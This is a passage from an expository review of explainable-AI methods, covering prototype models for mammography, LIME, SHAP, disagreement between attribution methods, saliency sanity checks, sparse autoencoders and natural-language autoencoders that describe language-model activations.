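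The model's prototypes did not always respond to the areas the radiologist had marked. Of the pixels to which they responded most strongly, 94 per cent lay within the mass, against 51 per cent for the ordinary ProtoPNet, but only 41 per cent lay on the parts of the edge that the radiologist had marked as relevant. The edge scores could also leak extra information about the cancer label, since the cancer formula uses the raw numbers. Barnett and colleagues kept the cancer labels out of the first stage of training, but the experiment with the missing fours and fives shows that this precaution isn't always enough. The formula is linear and has only three inputs, which limits how much leaked information it can use.

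*FPN-IAIA-BL* (Yang, Kishore and colleagues, 2024) describes a later system by some of the same researchers. It uses prototypes of several sizes and lets users configure how coarse or fine they are. This gives people more control over what the system compares, but a network still computes the similarity.

### Grote's defence of partly interpretable models

In *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023), the philosopher Thomas Grote discusses the mammography system at length and distinguishes strong from moderate interpretability by design. The strong form uses a simple model throughout, such as a regression formula or a decision tree. The moderate form combines a deep network with parts that people can understand, as Barnett and colleagues did in the mammography system.

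Grote defends the moderate kind for medicine. He thinks opacity matters there when it makes it harder to judge whether a model will work outside its training conditions, or for doctors to decide when to overrule it. Networks that detected Covid-19 from chest X-rays, for example, were often accurate only because they relied on text markers or the position of patients' shoulders. Simple models would avoid some of these problems, but Grote doubts they can replace deep networks on medical images, where all the major advances have come from deep learning. A network that has to use medical knowledge might keep most of the accuracy and be less likely to depend on text markers. He would prefer such a network, even if it were slightly less accurate on test data, to one that performs very well under some conditions and fails badly under others. He accepts that new results could overturn this argument.

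The mammography study gives Grote limited support. He considers it unclear how the system compares with unconstrained networks, and the figures of 0.84 and 0.87 from 75 masses don't settle the question. He also asks whether such designs give developers better control over a model, reduce doctors' errors, and would work for less well understood diseases. Barnett and colleagues leave testing the system with radiologists to future work.

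Grote also recommends BagNet as a compromise for clinical tasks, because its heatmaps are faithful and its accuracy is close to that of the best networks. Kim and colleagues found that people had trouble reading the heatmaps even though they are perfectly faithful, which counts against part of this recommendation. BagNet always predicts the class with the strongest heatmap. Participants saw four heatmaps for a bird and had to say which class BagNet had predicted, and they were right only about half the time, even on images it had classified correctly. Trained doctors might read the heatmaps better.

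Finally, Grote asks whether it matters if developers build such a map into a network's last layers or add it on top afterwards. It matters for the last step. In the mammography system, the edge scores produce the cancer score, so the question of fidelity doesn't arise. It matters much less for the earlier steps, because a deep network still turns the pixels into edge scores. A radiologist can check those scores against the image, but if the system labels a smooth edge as spiked, the prototype shows her which stored mass the network matched it to without showing why.

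## Explanations fitted to a black box afterwards

A hospital that already has an accurate neural network may not want to rebuild it around concepts or prototypes. It can instead run a second program that explains each of the network's scores. The two best-known programs of this kind, LIME and SHAP, date from 2016 and 2017. Both can explain a model without access to its weights, by changing its inputs and recording its outputs.

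### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME on the assumption that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near a single case. Suppose a network reads the notes on a patient and puts her chance of heart disease at 80 per cent. LIME explains this output in five steps:

1. It turns the notes into a list of parts, in this case words, and writes 1 for each word.
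2. It makes many variants of the notes by deleting words at random. A deleted word's 1 becomes a 0.
3. It runs the network on every variant and records the outputs.
4. It gives each variant a weight, which is higher the more the variant resembles the original notes.
5. It fits a linear model with only a few terms to the outputs, and errors on high-weight variants count most.

The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. If "breathless" has a coefficient of 0.3, deleting that word lowers the linear model's estimate by 30 percentage points.

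In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises:

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the network, x is the case to explain, and πₓ measures closeness to x. L is the mismatch between g and f in the neighbourhood of x, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. For linear models, Ribeiro and colleagues use:

L = sum over all variants of πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² ÷ σ²)

In these formulas, z is a variant as the network reads it, z′ is the same variant written as a list of ones and zeros, and D is its distance from the original. Ω rules out any model with more than a chosen number of terms. The number σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. If σ is 2, a variant at distance 1 gets a weight of 0.78 and one at distance 4 gets 0.02.

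LIME can expose serious faults in a classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues trained one to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94 per cent of the test messages correctly. LIME showed that it had classified one message by words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. Anyone can check this pattern without trusting LIME by counting the word in the data.

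Other explanations depend more on LIME's settings. Suppose the hospital's network gives a risk of 10 per cent at any blood pressure up to 140, and adds one percentage point for each unit above that. The patient's pressure is 135. LIME assigns blood pressure no effect if the neighbourhood is very small, and a positive effect on risk if it is large. The first result is right about patients almost identical to this one, but it would mislead a doctor who wanted to know how the risk would change if the patient's pressure rose by 10.

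LIME's random deletions add some uncertainty, which *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) says users should not overlook. This is the easiest problem to deal with, since a developer can run LIME several times and see whether the explanation changes.

### Choosing the parts and removing them

Before LIME can explain a prediction, somebody has to choose which parts of the input the explanation will refer to, which Ribeiro and colleagues call the interpretable representation. This representation need not match the variables that the network uses. A network may turn each word into hundreds of numbers, or read an image as three colour values per pixel, while LIME reports on whole words or on patches of similar pixels. The choice limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", which no list of important patches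 can explain because the colour covers the whole image.

Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, argue that the representation determines which question an explanation answers. They also point out that removing part of an input can be difficult. LIME can delete a word from a text, but an image classifier needs a value for every pixel, so LIME has to paint over a patch instead, commonly with the patch's average colour.

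The colour used to cover parts of an image can greatly change a network's prediction. Sokol and Flach used a photograph that a network classified as an Eskimo dog with 83 per cent probability. When they filled all but one of its patches with each patch's average colour, the probability was still 77 per cent. When they used black instead, it fell to 9 per cent. The average colours had preserved enough of the outlines for the network to recognise the dog.

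They then tested 100 images, dividing each into between 5 and 40 patches and covering the patches in eight different ways. Average colours hid less from the network than black, white, four other fixed colours or random colours, and the gap widened as the patches got smaller. The experiment measured changes in the network's outputs, not in LIME's explanations. But if a colour fails to hide a patch, the patch will look unimportant in the explanation even if the network depends on it.

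Tables of numbers cause a different problem. LIME commonly sorts each variable into ranges and records only whether a variant falls in the same range as the patient. Suppose the network's risk is 5 per cent for a blood pressure below 120, 10 per cent from 120 to 140, and 20 per cent above 140. The patient's pressure is 130. LIME gives her range a 1 and both other ranges a 0, so it compares her 10 per cent with an average of the other two. That average depends on how many variants come from each range:

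| Variants outside the patient's range | Their average risk | Apparent effect of being in the range 120 to 140 |
|---|---|---|
| Half below 120, half above 140 | 12.5% | Lowers risk by 2.5 points |
| Three quarters below 120, one quarter above 140 | 8.75% | Raises risk by 1.25 points |

The sign of the explanation changes between the two rows, even though the network is the same. Sokol and Flach derive this dependence on the sample algebraically and note that someone could use it to manipulate explanations. They recommend using a decision tree both to set the ranges and to produce the explanation, so that each range contains cases for which the black box gives similar predictions. On four datasets, trees formed groups of similar cases with far fewer ranges than the usual method, but they tested this on the true outcomes, not on a black box's predictions.

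These findings don't quite fit the displacement argument, which says that the explaining device is itself opaque. LIME's procedure is short and public, but the doctor sees only a list of coefficients, not the patches, paint, ranges and neighbourhood used to produce it. A developer can state all of these and repeat the explanation with different ones, which nobody can usefully do with a million weights.

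### Shapley values and the baseline

SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs using Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among the players of a game. The method starts from a baseline, a set of input values that represents no particular case. It then switches the inputs one at a time from their baseline to their actual values and records how much each switch changes the output. An input's effect can depend on the order of the switches, so its share is its average effect over all possible orders.

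The model f = a × b outputs 6 when a = 2 and b = 3. Suppose we switch the inputs from a baseline to these values, first a and then b. With a baseline of (0, 0), the output stays at 0 after we switch a and rises to 6 after we switch b. With a baseline of (1, 1), it rises from 1 to 2 and then to 6.

| Baseline | Order | Added by a | Added by b |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | a, then b | 0 | 6 |
| (0, 0) | b, then a | 6 | 0 |
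| (0, 0) | **Average** | **3** | **3** |
| (1, 1) | a, then b | 1 | 4 |
| (1, 1) | b, then a | 3 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | **Average** | **2** | **3** |

In each case the shares add up to the output minus the baseline output, which is 6 in the first case and 5 in the second. So whether a and b matter equally or b matters more depends on which baseline a person chose. The model's output of 6 doesn't determine which baseline is right.

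The same thing happens with the hospital's points formula, which puts the 62-year-old smoker's risk at 18 per cent. Compared with a patient who has no points, age accounts for about 10 percentage points of her risk and smoking for about 8. Compared with a non-smoker of her age, smoking accounts for 13.5 percentage points and age for none. A doctor urging her to give up smoking needs the second comparison, because she can't change her age.

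SHAP usually avoids choosing a single comparison patient. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, describe it as dividing the difference between a patient's prediction and an average prediction. But somebody still has to choose the patients who make up the average. If they come from a cardiac ward, where most patients may be old, age will get a smaller share than if they come from a general practice.

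The number of calculations also grows quickly with the number of inputs. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) could compute exact shares for a model with 7 inputs, because there are only 2⁷ = 128 ways to choose which inputs to switch. With 20 inputs there are more than a million, so they estimated the shares from 3,000 samples.

### Methods that disagree

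LIME and SHAP have many rivals. Several of these use the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly. Even for a model as simple as a × b, the methods give different answers at a = 2 and b = 3:

| Method | What it measures | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Change in output per unit of input | 3 | 2 |
| Gradient × input | The gradient multiplied by the input's value | 6 | 6 |
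| Shapley, baseline (0, 0) | Share of the rise from 0 to 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Shapley, baseline (1, 1) | Share of the rise from 1 to 6 | 2 | 3 |

The most important input is a in the first row and b in the last, and the other two rows are ties. The arithmetic is correct, and anyone can read the model. The results differ because the methods measure different things, so we have to define "mattered" before we can say which input mattered most.

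Krishna and colleagues studied how often explanation methods disagree in practice. They first interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used these methods. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. Most cared about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the output. They paid less attention to the exact numbers, which 24 of the 25 thought were not comparable between methods.

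The researchers turned these concerns into measurements. The simplest is:

feature agreement = number of inputs in both top-k lists ÷ k

If LIME's top three inputs for a patient are age, smoking and diabetes, and SHAP's are smoking, age and cholesterol, feature agreement is 2/3 because the lists share two of their three inputs. Rank agreement, which counts only inputs in the same position on both lists, is zero.

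They applied six methods to models trained on two tables of personal records and on collections of news articles and photographs. On records of 4,937 American defendants, with 7 inputs each, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods used to explain a neural network ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. On the news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which patches mattered, with a correlation of 0.90, but two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001. Agreement may therefore depend heavily on the size of the parts being scored.

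In a second study, 25 people from universities and companies each saw five pairs of explanations of the network's predictions about defendants. They said that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68 per cent of cases. When they had to choose between explanations that disagreed, they picked SHAP 67 per cent of the time and gradient × input 7 per cent of the time when each was an option. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and in another third they said that one explanation fitted their intuition better. Choosing by intuition is risky when the purpose is to find out whether a model has learned something unexpected.

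Fourteen of the participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Of these, seven relied on personal rules, such as using a favourite method, five had no way to decide, and only two proposed measuring something such as fidelity. The study's networks are old by current standards, but newer ones won't remove the kind of disagreement that arises even for a function as simple as a × b.

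*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This could be a real improvement if the training makes a model behave more simply near each case. But agreement is weaker evidence that the explanations are right when developers have trained the model to produce it than when it occurs without such training.

### Heatmaps of networks that have learned nothing

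Fidelity is hard to measure for heatmaps, because nobody has a list of the pixels that mattered to the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tests heatmaps without such a list. A network's weights contain everything it learned in training, so a map that explains what the network learned should change when random numbers replace the weights.

Their illustration is a model with two inputs, f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose gradient is (w₁, w₂), so any change in the weights changes the explanation. For real networks, they randomized the weights from the last layer back until no trained layer remained, and separately randomized one layer at a time while leaving the others trained. They compared the maps before and after. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), they also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which had no real relation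 to the images, and checked whether the maps differed from those of properly trained networks.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reports that plain gradient maps changed a great deal as the network was randomized, as they should. But guided backpropagation, which ignores negative gradients as it works back through the network, kept producing a similar picture even when the network was completely random. Guided Grad-CAM, a related method, had the same fault. The textbook concludes that both are essentially edge detectors. They outline the bird in a photograph, and a viewer naturally assumes that the network relied on the bird.

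Other researchers have extended and disputed these results:

- *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found that another method, layer-wise relevance propagation, still showed a bird's shape after several blocks of a network had random weights. A modified version removed much of the shape.
- *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that leave gradients unmodified do respond to random weights.
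- *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that other factors can confound the comparison between trained and random networks. On tasks designed to exclude them, guided backpropagation did as well as plain gradients.

The last result makes it less certain that guided backpropagation deserves its bad reputation, but it doesn't affect the reasoning behind the test. The test sets a minimum standard. It rules out maps that stay the same whatever the network has learned, since nobody could use them to find out what that is, but a map that passes may still be wrong. The test is also a good answer to the worry that only another opaque device could check an explanation, because a developer can randomize the weights and compare two pictures without understanding either the network or the method.

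### Limits that apply to many methods at once

In 2024 Bilodeau and colleagues published an impossibility theorem about methods that give each input a share of the output. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) reports the group's finding that many popular methods "perform no better than random attribution". The theorem concerns what can happen with models as flexible as neural networks, so it doesn't mean every explanation is as bad as a guess.

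An input's Shapley value may not show how a model's output changes with that input. Consider two models with one input each, f(x) = x and h(x) = 3x − 2x². Both give 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the actual value x = 1, so the Shapley value of x is 1 in both. But if x rises to 1.1, the first model's output rises to 1.1 and the second's falls to 0.88. A patient who learned only that x had contributed 1 to her score would not know whether to increase x or reduce it.

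She could find out by having someone run the model at 1.1. This fits another finding Oh reports from Bilodeau and colleagues, that methods designed for a specific task can be reliable. Buijsman's defence of counterfactual explanations relies on the same kind of check.

More recently, Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, proved a result about changing populations. Suppose an explanation that is simpler than the true model does nearly as well on the original cases, but is systematically wrong about one group. If the population then shifts towards that group:

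explanation's extra error ≥ λδ − ε₀

Here δ is its average extra error within the group, λ is the strength of the shift, and ε₀ limits the original difference in error. The same reasoning applies when the simpler account describes a network. The three-line rule in the earlier example matched the hospital's network for 96 per cent of patients, but perhaps for only 22 of the 40 who were under 50. If half of all patients were under 50, the rule would match for about 77 per cent. The theorem assumes that such a group exists, so in practice it matters whether anyone has looked for one.

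Li also simulated 10,000 credit scores from a known linear formula with four inputs, trained five kinds of black box to predict them accurately, and explained each one with SHAP. All five explanations ranked recent credit inquiries first and length of credit history second, but two reversed the order of the last two inputs. The share attributed to credit history ranged from 27.7 to 35.4, compared with a true value of 31.25. These differences are modest, and some may accurately reflect differences between the models. They matter more to a lender who wants to know what drives credit scores than to one who wants to know what its own model does.

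People can also make explanations misleading on purpose, for instance to make a biased model look fair.

### Simplifying as scientists do

Rudin and other critics argue that an explanation that differs from the model must misrepresent it. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, accepts this but denies that it prevents understanding. Scientists learn from deliberate falsehoods, which philosophers call idealizations. For example, the ideal gas law treats molecules as if they never interacted, and a well-known model of why vampire bats share food assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually.

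Fleisher finds three benefits of idealization in LIME. Idealization makes the explanation simple enough to understand. It shows what makes no difference, as the ideal gas law does by setting interactions between molecules to zero. And it isolates one pattern among many, such as the effect of small changes a loan applicant could realistically make.

The second benefit is doubtful. Physicists know why the gas law leaves out interactions, and roughly when they have to be included. In LIME, a patch of an image may have a coefficient of zero because the network ignores it, because filling it with the average colour failed to hide it, or because LIME had already reached its limit on terms. The user sees the same zero in all three cases, but it is a flag in Fleisher's sense only in the first.

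He counts a simplified explanation as an idealization only if accurate predictions and other evidence support it, as they must for scientific models. He concedes that current methods may often fall short, citing the disagreements that Krishna and colleagues found. His argument therefore defeats the claim that post hoc explanations can never give understanding, but testing is still needed to establish whether a particular explanation does.

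In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2019) compares a useful simplification to a subway map, which distorts distances and the positions of tunnels but must have the right lines, stations and intersections. Páez argues that a simple model standing in for a black box must fit it well enough for the purpose, come with enough information about where it fails, and be comprehensible to its intended users. A tree that approximates the hospital's network could meet these demands if the developer stated for which patients it was unreliable.

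Unlike Fleisher, Páez criticises LIME. Changing inputs and observing outputs yields only generalisations from a few trials, and Páez thinks that understanding a decision requires some grasp of how the model works as a whole. This standard is too high for some purposes. If the doctor wants to know whether this patient's score would be lower if she had not smoked, he can find out by running the network once. But Páez is right that the doctor learns little about the next patient this way, and he can't tell from a list of LIME coefficients how far they apply beyond this patient.

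### Defences from science and medicine

Oh defends post hoc explanation in scientific research, where people use a model to learn about something else, such as a disease. He requires "bounded factivity", meaning that an explanation must be true within limits that researchers have stated, and he wants them to test what it suggests. If an explanation of a diagnostic model points to a protein, biologists can study it in the laboratory. They may make a discovery even if the explanation was wrong about the model.

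This works well for researchers, who have time to test a hint before they rely on it, but a doctor who must decide on a drug this afternoon doesn't have that time. Oh also limits his defence to models that researchers can access and explanations that have been shown to capture something about the model. This excludes methods that do no better than chance, but someone still has to identify them.

Hatherley and colleagues accept that post hoc explanations don't reproduce a network's reasoning, but argue that they can still be useful in medicine by helping doctors predict how a system will behave, make more accurate decisions and justify those decisions. They recommend combining explanations with information about how developers built and tested the system, and suggest showing doctors several explanations instead of one.

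Both defences appeal to human experts, whose accounts of their own reasoning are often reconstructions. Oh cites studies in which experts' attention did not match the reasons they reported, yet people trust experts. The comparison is fair, but it mainly supports trusting a judgement with a good record. It doesn't show that the reconstruction gives any further reason for trust.

The strongest evidence that Hatherley and colleagues offer is a study by Julian Senoner and colleagues. Radiologists looking for lung lesions on chest X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when they saw heatmaps with an AI system's outputs than when they saw the outputs alone. With the heatmaps, they were also more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge that in other studies explanations have made the joint performance of people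 and AI worse, and they call for more research into when explanations help.

A hospital may need only a gain in accuracy. That gain doesn't show that the heatmaps were faithful, because a heatmap could help by drawing a radiologist's attention to an unusual area that the network had not used. Researchers could test whether the gain depended on faithful heatmaps by giving another group of radiologists the same outputs but heatmaps from a network with randomized weights.

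## Reading the activations of a neural network

Developers with full access to a network can also examine what it computes between input and output. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, and passes it to the next layer. The developer of the hospital's heart network could print the activations for any patient, but wouldn't know which of the numbers, if any, concerned the patient's arteries.

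Most research on reading activations deals with language models, the networks behind chatbots. A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes an activation for each token at each layer. Researchers can make an activation readable by rewriting it as a sum of a few learned parts and labeling the parts. A newer method is to train a second language model to describe the activation in English. Both methods put a new device between people and the network, so the displacement argument applies to them.

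### Writing an activation as a sum of features

Reading a network one neuron at a time rarely works, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network has more features than neurons. Each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and only a few are active at once. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover these directions. Its encoder calculates how strongly each feature is present, and its decoder adds the features back together:

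activation ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b

The d's are the directions, the z's are the strengths, and b is a fixed list of numbers. There are often 32 times as many features as numbers in the activation, but nearly all the strengths are zero for any one token. In the form given by Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, training mainly minimises:

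squared difference between the activation and the sum + λ × penalty for using many features

The penalty can determine which features the autoencoder finds. For example, the activation (3, 4) equals both 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) and 5 × (0.6, 0.8). If the penalty is λ times the total strength, it is 7λ for the first expression and 5λ for the second, so training favours the second, whether or not (0.6, 0.8) functions as a unit in the network.

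Training doesn't reward features for being readable, so researchers have to label them afterwards. They collect passages in which a feature is strongly active and ask a person or a language model what the passages have in common. To score the label, they can mark some tokens in new passages and ask a language model to use only the label to judge whether the marks show where the feature is active.

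A label can pass this test and still be wrong about what the feature does. If a feature of the heart network responded to a certain blood test, the label "older smokers" might predict its activity quite well. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) notes that the OpenAI researchers who first automated such labelling acknowledged this problem. A label based on a correlation may fail when the data change.

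### Whether the features are the network's own

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same network with the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with a counterpart in another and counted the two as shared if their directions were similar enough. Two autoencoders trained on a small language model, each with about 33,000 features, shared 42 per cent of them. Two trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 features, shared 30 per cent. When they trained nine autoencoders on the small model, about 35 per cent of the features in each appeared in none of the others.

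Many of the features not shared between training runs were easy to label. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single training run therefore misses features that people could have interpreted.

Autoencoders that penalise the total strength of their features agreed with each other more than those using the newer TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features. Longer training also increased agreement, and earlier researchers had found more than 90 per cent agreement between smaller autoencoders. But agreement fell as the number of features grew. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a complete list of what the network uses.

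Leask and colleagues tested whether autoencoders find basic units, meaning a single complete set of features that can't be divided further. When they added features from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one, some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller autoencoder had missed information. They then trained another autoencoder on the larger one's directions and found that many could be split. A feature for "Einstein" split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

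Larger autoencoders combine features because using fewer at once reduces the penalty. A small autoencoder might have one feature for each of three colours and three shapes, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A large one has room for a separate feature for each of the nine combinations, so it can represent the blue square with one. Leask and colleagues consider the number of features a subjective choice and recommend trying several sizes for each task.

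These results resemble the Rashomon effect, in which many models fit the same data. Different descriptions of an activation can all be accurate, so the results don't show that the features are false. But some researchers had hoped to list every feature in a model and so show, for example, that it would never lie. That would require a complete list, and these experiments give little reason to expect one.

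Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) raised a more serious doubt in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They applied the test that had exposed flaws in some heatmaps, replacing a language model's weights with random numbers. They then trained autoencoders on its activations and had another language model label and score the features. In many settings, especially with larger models, the labels scored about as well as those for a trained model. As a control, they kept the trained weights but fed the model fresh random noise in place of each token, and the scores fell almost to chance.

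Heap and colleagues partly defend the method. A random network still passes on much of the structure of its input text, and an autoencoder may describe that structure correctly. They also found that features in random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, while features in trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers. The labels may therefore be right about when a feature is active, but a high average score doesn't show that the feature reflects anything the network learned.

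Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. In some versions they fixed the directions, or the patterns that activate each feature, at random values. In another, the directions could turn by at most about 37 degrees from a random start. These versions did almost as well as ordinary autoencoders on the usual tests:

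| Test | Ordinary autoencoders | Partly random autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Scores for labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Matching features to known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to a model's knowledge | 0.72 | 0.73 |

They also created artificial activations from 3,200 known features and measured reconstruction by the share of variance explained:

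variance explained = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared distance from the mean activation)

The reconstruction score is the share of variance explained, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for a method that always returns the mean. When some features were much more common than others, four autoencoder designs each explained about 71 per cent of the variance. One of them, TopK, recovered 43 per cent of the true features. The other three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common features. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent and the others almost none. So an autoencoder can find the true features if its assumptions suit the data, but researchers can't tell from the reconstruction score whether it has.

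*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, reconstruction can't separate them without further assumptions. No design can remove this limit by itself. The hospital had this problem when nurses typed one blood-pressure reading into both boxes.

### Changing a feature and watching the output

Researchers can test a label more directly by changing the feature and running the network. Šekrst and Geld describe an example from research on Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model made by Anthropic. When researchers asked it for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a feature labelled "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and substituted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

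The features came from a substitute network that researchers had trained to imitate the original, but the new answer came from the original. If the substitute had misrepresented the original, the predicted answer would probably not have appeared. Šekrst and Geld therefore think the test reduces the problem without removing it. The test was also slow, because mapping the features took a lot of work for each prompt.

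The partly random autoencoders show that a successful edit doesn't prove a feature is one of the network's basic units, but the developer may not need that proof. If people can use a label to correctly predict how an edit will change the output, they have learned something about the network that they could not have learned from the label's score.

### What the interpreter contributes

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that an explanation can be right or wrong about what is inside a network. In their view, a network that handles new cases must have learned some structure in its training data. They call its computations over learned representations the "ur-explanation" of its behaviour. A human-written explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer.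 The three-line rule for the heart network fails this standard because it matches only the network's outputs.

They also argue that the best explanation depends on who wants it. An explanation is theory-laden because interpreters bring their own concepts and assumptions. Anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that features are directions and that few are active at once. Choosing TopK adds the assumption that a feature is rarely both weak and important. An explanation is also value-laden, because someone who wants a rough way to steer a model needs less precision than someone who must guarantee its safety. The interpreter also has to choose how to measure precision.

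The two parts of their view are compatible, just as a map can be accurate about a city and still leave out what cyclists need. But matching activations isn't enough to pick out one explanation, as the two exact sums for (3, 4) show. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a model has only one ur-explanation, and their account of representation suggests how to look for it. An activation represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information, and planting the information where it doesn't belong can cause a mistake. The California experiment caused such a mistake, which makes it better evidence than a reconstruction score.

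### Training a model to describe activations

Even with labelled features, people have to work out what a combination of them means. In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that writes whole descriptions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with the model they want to understand and make two further copies:

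1. The verbalizer takes one activation and writes a description of it in four or five short passages.
2. The reconstructor, which lacks the later layers, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.

They train the two together to minimise:

loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

h is the activation, z is the description, and AR(z) is the reconstructor's attempt to reproduce h. The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared differences between the entries of h and AR(z). The reconstructor learns to bring AR(z) closer to h, and the verbalizer receives more reward for descriptions that help it do so. The researchers report the share of variance explained, using this loss as the average squared error. If the loss is 0.3 and the average squared distance from the mean is 1, the share is 0.7.

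An untrained verbalizer produces nonsense, so both copies need initial training. The researchers gave passages of text to another model, Claude Opus 4.5, and asked it to list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer learned to produce these lists from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce activations from the lists. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that their instructions are "deliberately" leading and introduce unknown biases. Variance explained was usually 0.3 to 0.4 after this stage, and it rose to 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of the joint training.

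The loss does not require a description to be true, or even readable. In some early runs without the initial training, descriptions became garbled while variance explained went up. The researchers therefore penalise a verbalizer that departs too far from the style it first learned. They also looked for a hidden code by paraphrasing descriptions, reordering their passages and translating the descriptions into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the words.

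They then had a language model compare the claims in descriptions with the text that Claude Opus 4.6 was processing. The share of claims that the text supported depended on how specific they were:

| Kind of claim | Example | Supported by the text |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text concerns the records of a Korean dynasty | 64% |
| Named person or thing | The text mentions a particular king | 28% |
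| Specific detail | The text contains a particular quotation | 24% |

Most false claims were related to the text. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more often true. Deleting a true claim also harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too noisy to identify which individual claims were true.

These figures cover only claims about the text, which anyone can read. The descriptions also contain claims about what the model is planning or suspects, which are the main reason for using the method. Nobody knows whether these claims are true as often.

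### Good reconstruction from false descriptions

A later experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, tested how far the results depend on the initial training. The researchers trained one verbalizer in the normal way. For another, they asked Claude to write false statements about each passage, and used those for the initial training. A language model then judged how many claims in the resulting descriptions were plausible, meaning true of the text:

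| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after initial training | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after initial training | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The version that started from false descriptions reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal one, although 99.3 per cent of its claims were implausible. In the normal version, the share of plausible claims fell during the joint training.

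This is possible because the reconstructor doesn't need a true description. If a verbalizer always writes "cats" for texts about dogs and "dogs" for texts about cats, the reconstructor can learn the swap and reproduce the activations perfectly. Šekrst and Geld centre their criticism on this point, arguing that reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation. A cloakroom ticket similarly identifies a coat without describing it. In the Qwen experiment, the false descriptions also tended to quote the last word of the text correctly, which may have supplied much of the information needed for reconstruction.

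The joint training did remove some false material. When the researchers added the same irrelevant sentence to every initial description, it disappeared within the first eighth of the training, since a sentence that never changes can't help tell activations apart. But the training removes words that don't help reconstruction, so it can keep a false claim that does.

The experiment used a small model and relatively little data, so its rates may not apply to larger models. The verbalizer for Claude Opus 4.6 produced true claims far more often, yet it explained only 0.61 of the variance. Anyone who compared the verbalizers by reconstruction alone would therefore prefer the one whose claims were less often true.

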